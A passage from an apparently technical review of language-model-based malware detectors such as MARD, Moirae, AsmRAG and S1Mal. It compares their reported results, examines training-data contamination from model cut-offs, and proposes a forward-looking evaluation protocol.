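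Moirae's accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92% on apps from 2017 to 2021, but by 2021 it caught only about 77% of the malware. Two minutes may not be enough to trigger behaviour that depends on a particular date, place or message. In a test on CICMalDroid, information about screens was the most useful, with 86% accuracy on its own, while system calls alone caught only 55% of the malware.

### One baseline, two scores

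Both Android studies use CL-Malware for comparison, but its reported accuracy on apps from 2021 is 71.4% in *MARD* and 61.5% in *Moirae*. Neither paper explains the difference.

Different samples probably account for much of the gap. The first study drew 14,090 apps from AndroZoo and the second 16,216. Their labeling rules were nearly the same. One study counted an app as malicious if more than ten antivirus products flagged it, and the other required at least ten. Both studies seem to have used far fewer test apps for 2021. The smallest test set that fits the first study's accuracy and F1 has 140 apps, and the second study's figures suggest about 200. With samples that small, chance alone could produce a gap of about ten points.

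The two versions of CL-Malware may also have received different numbers of monthly labels. The *Moirae* study trained it on apps from 2011 to 2016 and mentions no later labels. *MARD* describes it as continually updated but doesn't give the number of labels per month. If the *Moirae* version received no labels after 2016, that study's comparison shows how a detector ages without updates and provides little evidence about continual learning.

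The *Moirae* study has another inconsistency. For 2017 to 2021 as a whole, it reports a higher accuracy for Moirae than for CL-Malware (89.2% against 84.9%) but a lower F1 (79.6% against 85.1%). These figures are consistent only if about a quarter of Moirae's test apps were malicious, compared with half of CL-Malware's. If half of Moirae's had been malicious too, and its rates of missed malware and false alarms had stayed the same, its accuracy and F1 would both have been about 87%, roughly two points above CL-Malware's.

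### Similar code and fixed questions

Language models can also help without writing rules or verdicts. *AsmRAG* (Karbab, 2026) uses one to search for familiar pieces of code. A program consists of many functions, and a malware writer can disguise each one without changing what it does, for example by replacing "increment" with "add one" or inserting instructions that have no effect.

AsmRAG passes each function to Qwen3-Embedding, a model that turns text or code into a list of numbers. Ideally, functions that do the same job get similar lists even if their instructions differ. The program then finds the most similar functions in a database of labelled code, and nearby malicious matches raise a function's score. If the share of suspicious functions,

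$$\Omega = \frac{\text{suspicious functions}}{\text{all functions examined}},$$

exceeds a threshold, the file counts as malicious. An analyst can see the known malicious function that most resembles the suspect code. AsmRAG had an F1 of about 96% on 40,814 Windows programs that included 17 malware families.

This design is easy to update because Karbab can add the functions of confirmed malware to the database without retraining the language model. However, a malware writer can lower $\Omega$ by adding harmless functions. If 30 of a program's 200 functions are suspicious, $\Omega$ is 15%. Adding 800 harmless functions that the detector does not filter out as standard library code reduces it to 3%.

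*A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (Basciano, Farina and Monteleone, 2026) tests a newer kind of model, which takes a text and a question with set answers, such as yes or no, and returns a probability for each answer without writing any text. The first of these "System One" models appeared in September 2026. A security team can set its own threshold on a probability, whereas a written verdict offers no reliable way to reduce false alarms.

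Basciano and colleagues summarised each program in plain text and asked 13 language models a single question, whether it was malware. The ROC-AUC ranged from 0.40, worse than guessing, to 0.86. Asking 32 questions about specific behaviours and combining the answers with boosted trees worked better for every model. Their final system, S1Mal, combines these answers with the internal numbers of one model, CLM-8B, and reached 0.9946. A classifier trained directly on the facts in the summaries reached 0.9901, so the language model added little.

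S1Mal's threshold was set to flag 1% of the harmless files in a validation set. It flagged 1.45% of the harmless test files, even though they came from the same collection. Another organisation would have to check the threshold on its own files, which could differ more from the validation set.

Tests on BODMAS also have a weakness, because much of its malware is duplicate code. When Basciano and colleagues kept only one malicious file from each group with identical executable code, they removed 79.8% of the collection's malware. Saul and colleagues mention no such step, so the same code may appear many times in both Trident's training data and the tests behind its average.

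### The answers may already be in the training data

A language model's knowledge cut-off is the date its training data end. Tests of these systems usually sort the malware by date, train the older detectors on the earlier part and test all the detectors on the later part. That order may not matter for a language model, because both parts can predate its cut-off. For example, apps from 2017 and 2021 both predate a cut-off of January 2025.

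The table compares the language models with the files used to test them over time.

| System | Language model | Date of the malicious test data |
|---|---|---|
| Trident | Gemini 3 Pro, cut-off January 2025 | October 2019 to September 2020 |
| MARD | Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Coder | 2017 to 2021 |
| Moirae | MiniMax-M3 and GLM-5.1 | 2017 to 2021 |
| S1Mal | CLM-8B, built on Qwen3-8B | January to September 2020 |

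*MARD* and *Moirae* don't discuss training cut-offs. Qwen3 dates from 2025, and the models in *Moirae* are newer still, so all four test periods almost certainly fall years before the models' cut-offs. AsmRAG has a similar problem, because some of its programs come from public collections released by 2020 and its embedding model belongs to the Qwen3 series. DRIFT avoids this problem because its three exercises used only names from 2017 to 2019 and the tests began in 2020.

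Earlier training could help Gemini in several ways. It may have trained on an analysis of the test file itself, or on articles about the file's malware family. Even without either, it may have trained on later reports about which attack techniques became common. When it writes rules from malware of September 2019, it could then favour the techniques that remained in use in 2020, which an analyst working in 2019 could not have known.

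This last advantage matters most for claims about drift. On the day a company installs a detector, the detector can legitimately use general information about malware, but it then has to classify malware that appears after its model's cut-off. Tests on older malware can't measure how quickly the detector will lose accuracy, and they also favour it over the baselines. CL-Malware was trained on apps up to 2016 and tested on apps from up to five years later, all of which predate Gemini 3 Pro's cut-off.

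Saul and colleagues acknowledge this problem and tried to check how much it mattered. They collected 4,896 malicious Windows programs first seen in 2026, about a year after Gemini's cut-off. A newer version of Gemini with the same cut-off wrote rules from 4,307 of them, and these rules caught 93.9% of the other 589. The original rules had caught 94.2% of the BODMAS malware. Saul and colleagues conclude that earlier exposure does not explain the original rules' success.

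The test makes it unlikely that Gemini can write good rules only for malware in its training data, but it doesn't show whether the rules keep working over time. Saul and colleagues chose the programs to cover as many of 520 families as possible and did not require the training files to be older than the test files, so the same families could appear in both groups. They also had no harmless programs from 2026, so they screened the new rules against harmless files from the old collection. Nobody knows how many current programs those rules would wrongly flag.

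In a less reassuring experiment by Chawla and Prasad, cited by Basciano and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly classified 80.1% of Windows programs from their decompiled code, but only 64.2% of programs from 2025. The drop might reflect missing training data, but the newer programs may also have been harder to classify. Boosted trees were 98.5% accurate in the same study.

### A test that looks ahead

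To find out whether these detectors age more slowly, researchers need to freeze one and test it on files that appeared after its model's cut-off. They could proceed as follows:

1. Choose a language model with a published cut-off, and write the rules or prompts using only labelled files from before a fixed date, no earlier than that cut-off. Set the thresholds on those files too.
2. Train an ordinary detector on the same labelled files. Keep one copy frozen and update another every month.
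3. Collect malicious and harmless files first seen after the fixed date, remove near-copies, and block the language model from searching the internet.
4. Wait until the labels settle, which took at least 90 days for EMBER2024.
5. Report missed malware and false alarms for every month, with the number of files behind each figure.

The test should cover well over nine months, because even Drebin's performance barely declined in its first nine. By October 2026, about 20 months had passed since Gemini 3's cut-off, so researchers could begin with existing files and might not have to wait that long.

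They could also measure how much a model benefits from having trained on material about the test malware. If $R$ is the share of malware caught in the months just before and just after the cut-off, then

$$G = (R_{\text{before}} - R_{\text{after}})_{\text{language model}} - (R_{\text{before}} - R_{\text{after}})_{\text{ordinary detector}}$$

compares the fall in the language model's results with the fall in those of an ordinary detector trained on files older than both periods. Suppose the language model drops from 94% to 85% and the ordinary detector from 92% to 88%. The malware probably became somewhat harder to detect, which would explain about 4 points of the language model's decline. The other 5 points could be the advantage it had from its training data. The estimate would probably be too low if people take months to publish reports about new malware, because the model would then have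 seen little about the last files before its cut-off either.

Collecting the files would be the hardest part. Saul and colleagues had limited access to VirusTotal, and the archive that supplied their 2026 malware does not list harmless programs, which copyright often prevents researchers from sharing. A model run by an outside company can also become unavailable during the test. Google withdrew access to Gemini 3 Pro Preview during Saul and colleagues' 2026 experiment, so they had to finish with its successor. A long test would be safer with a model that researchers can download and keep, such as Qwen3-8B.
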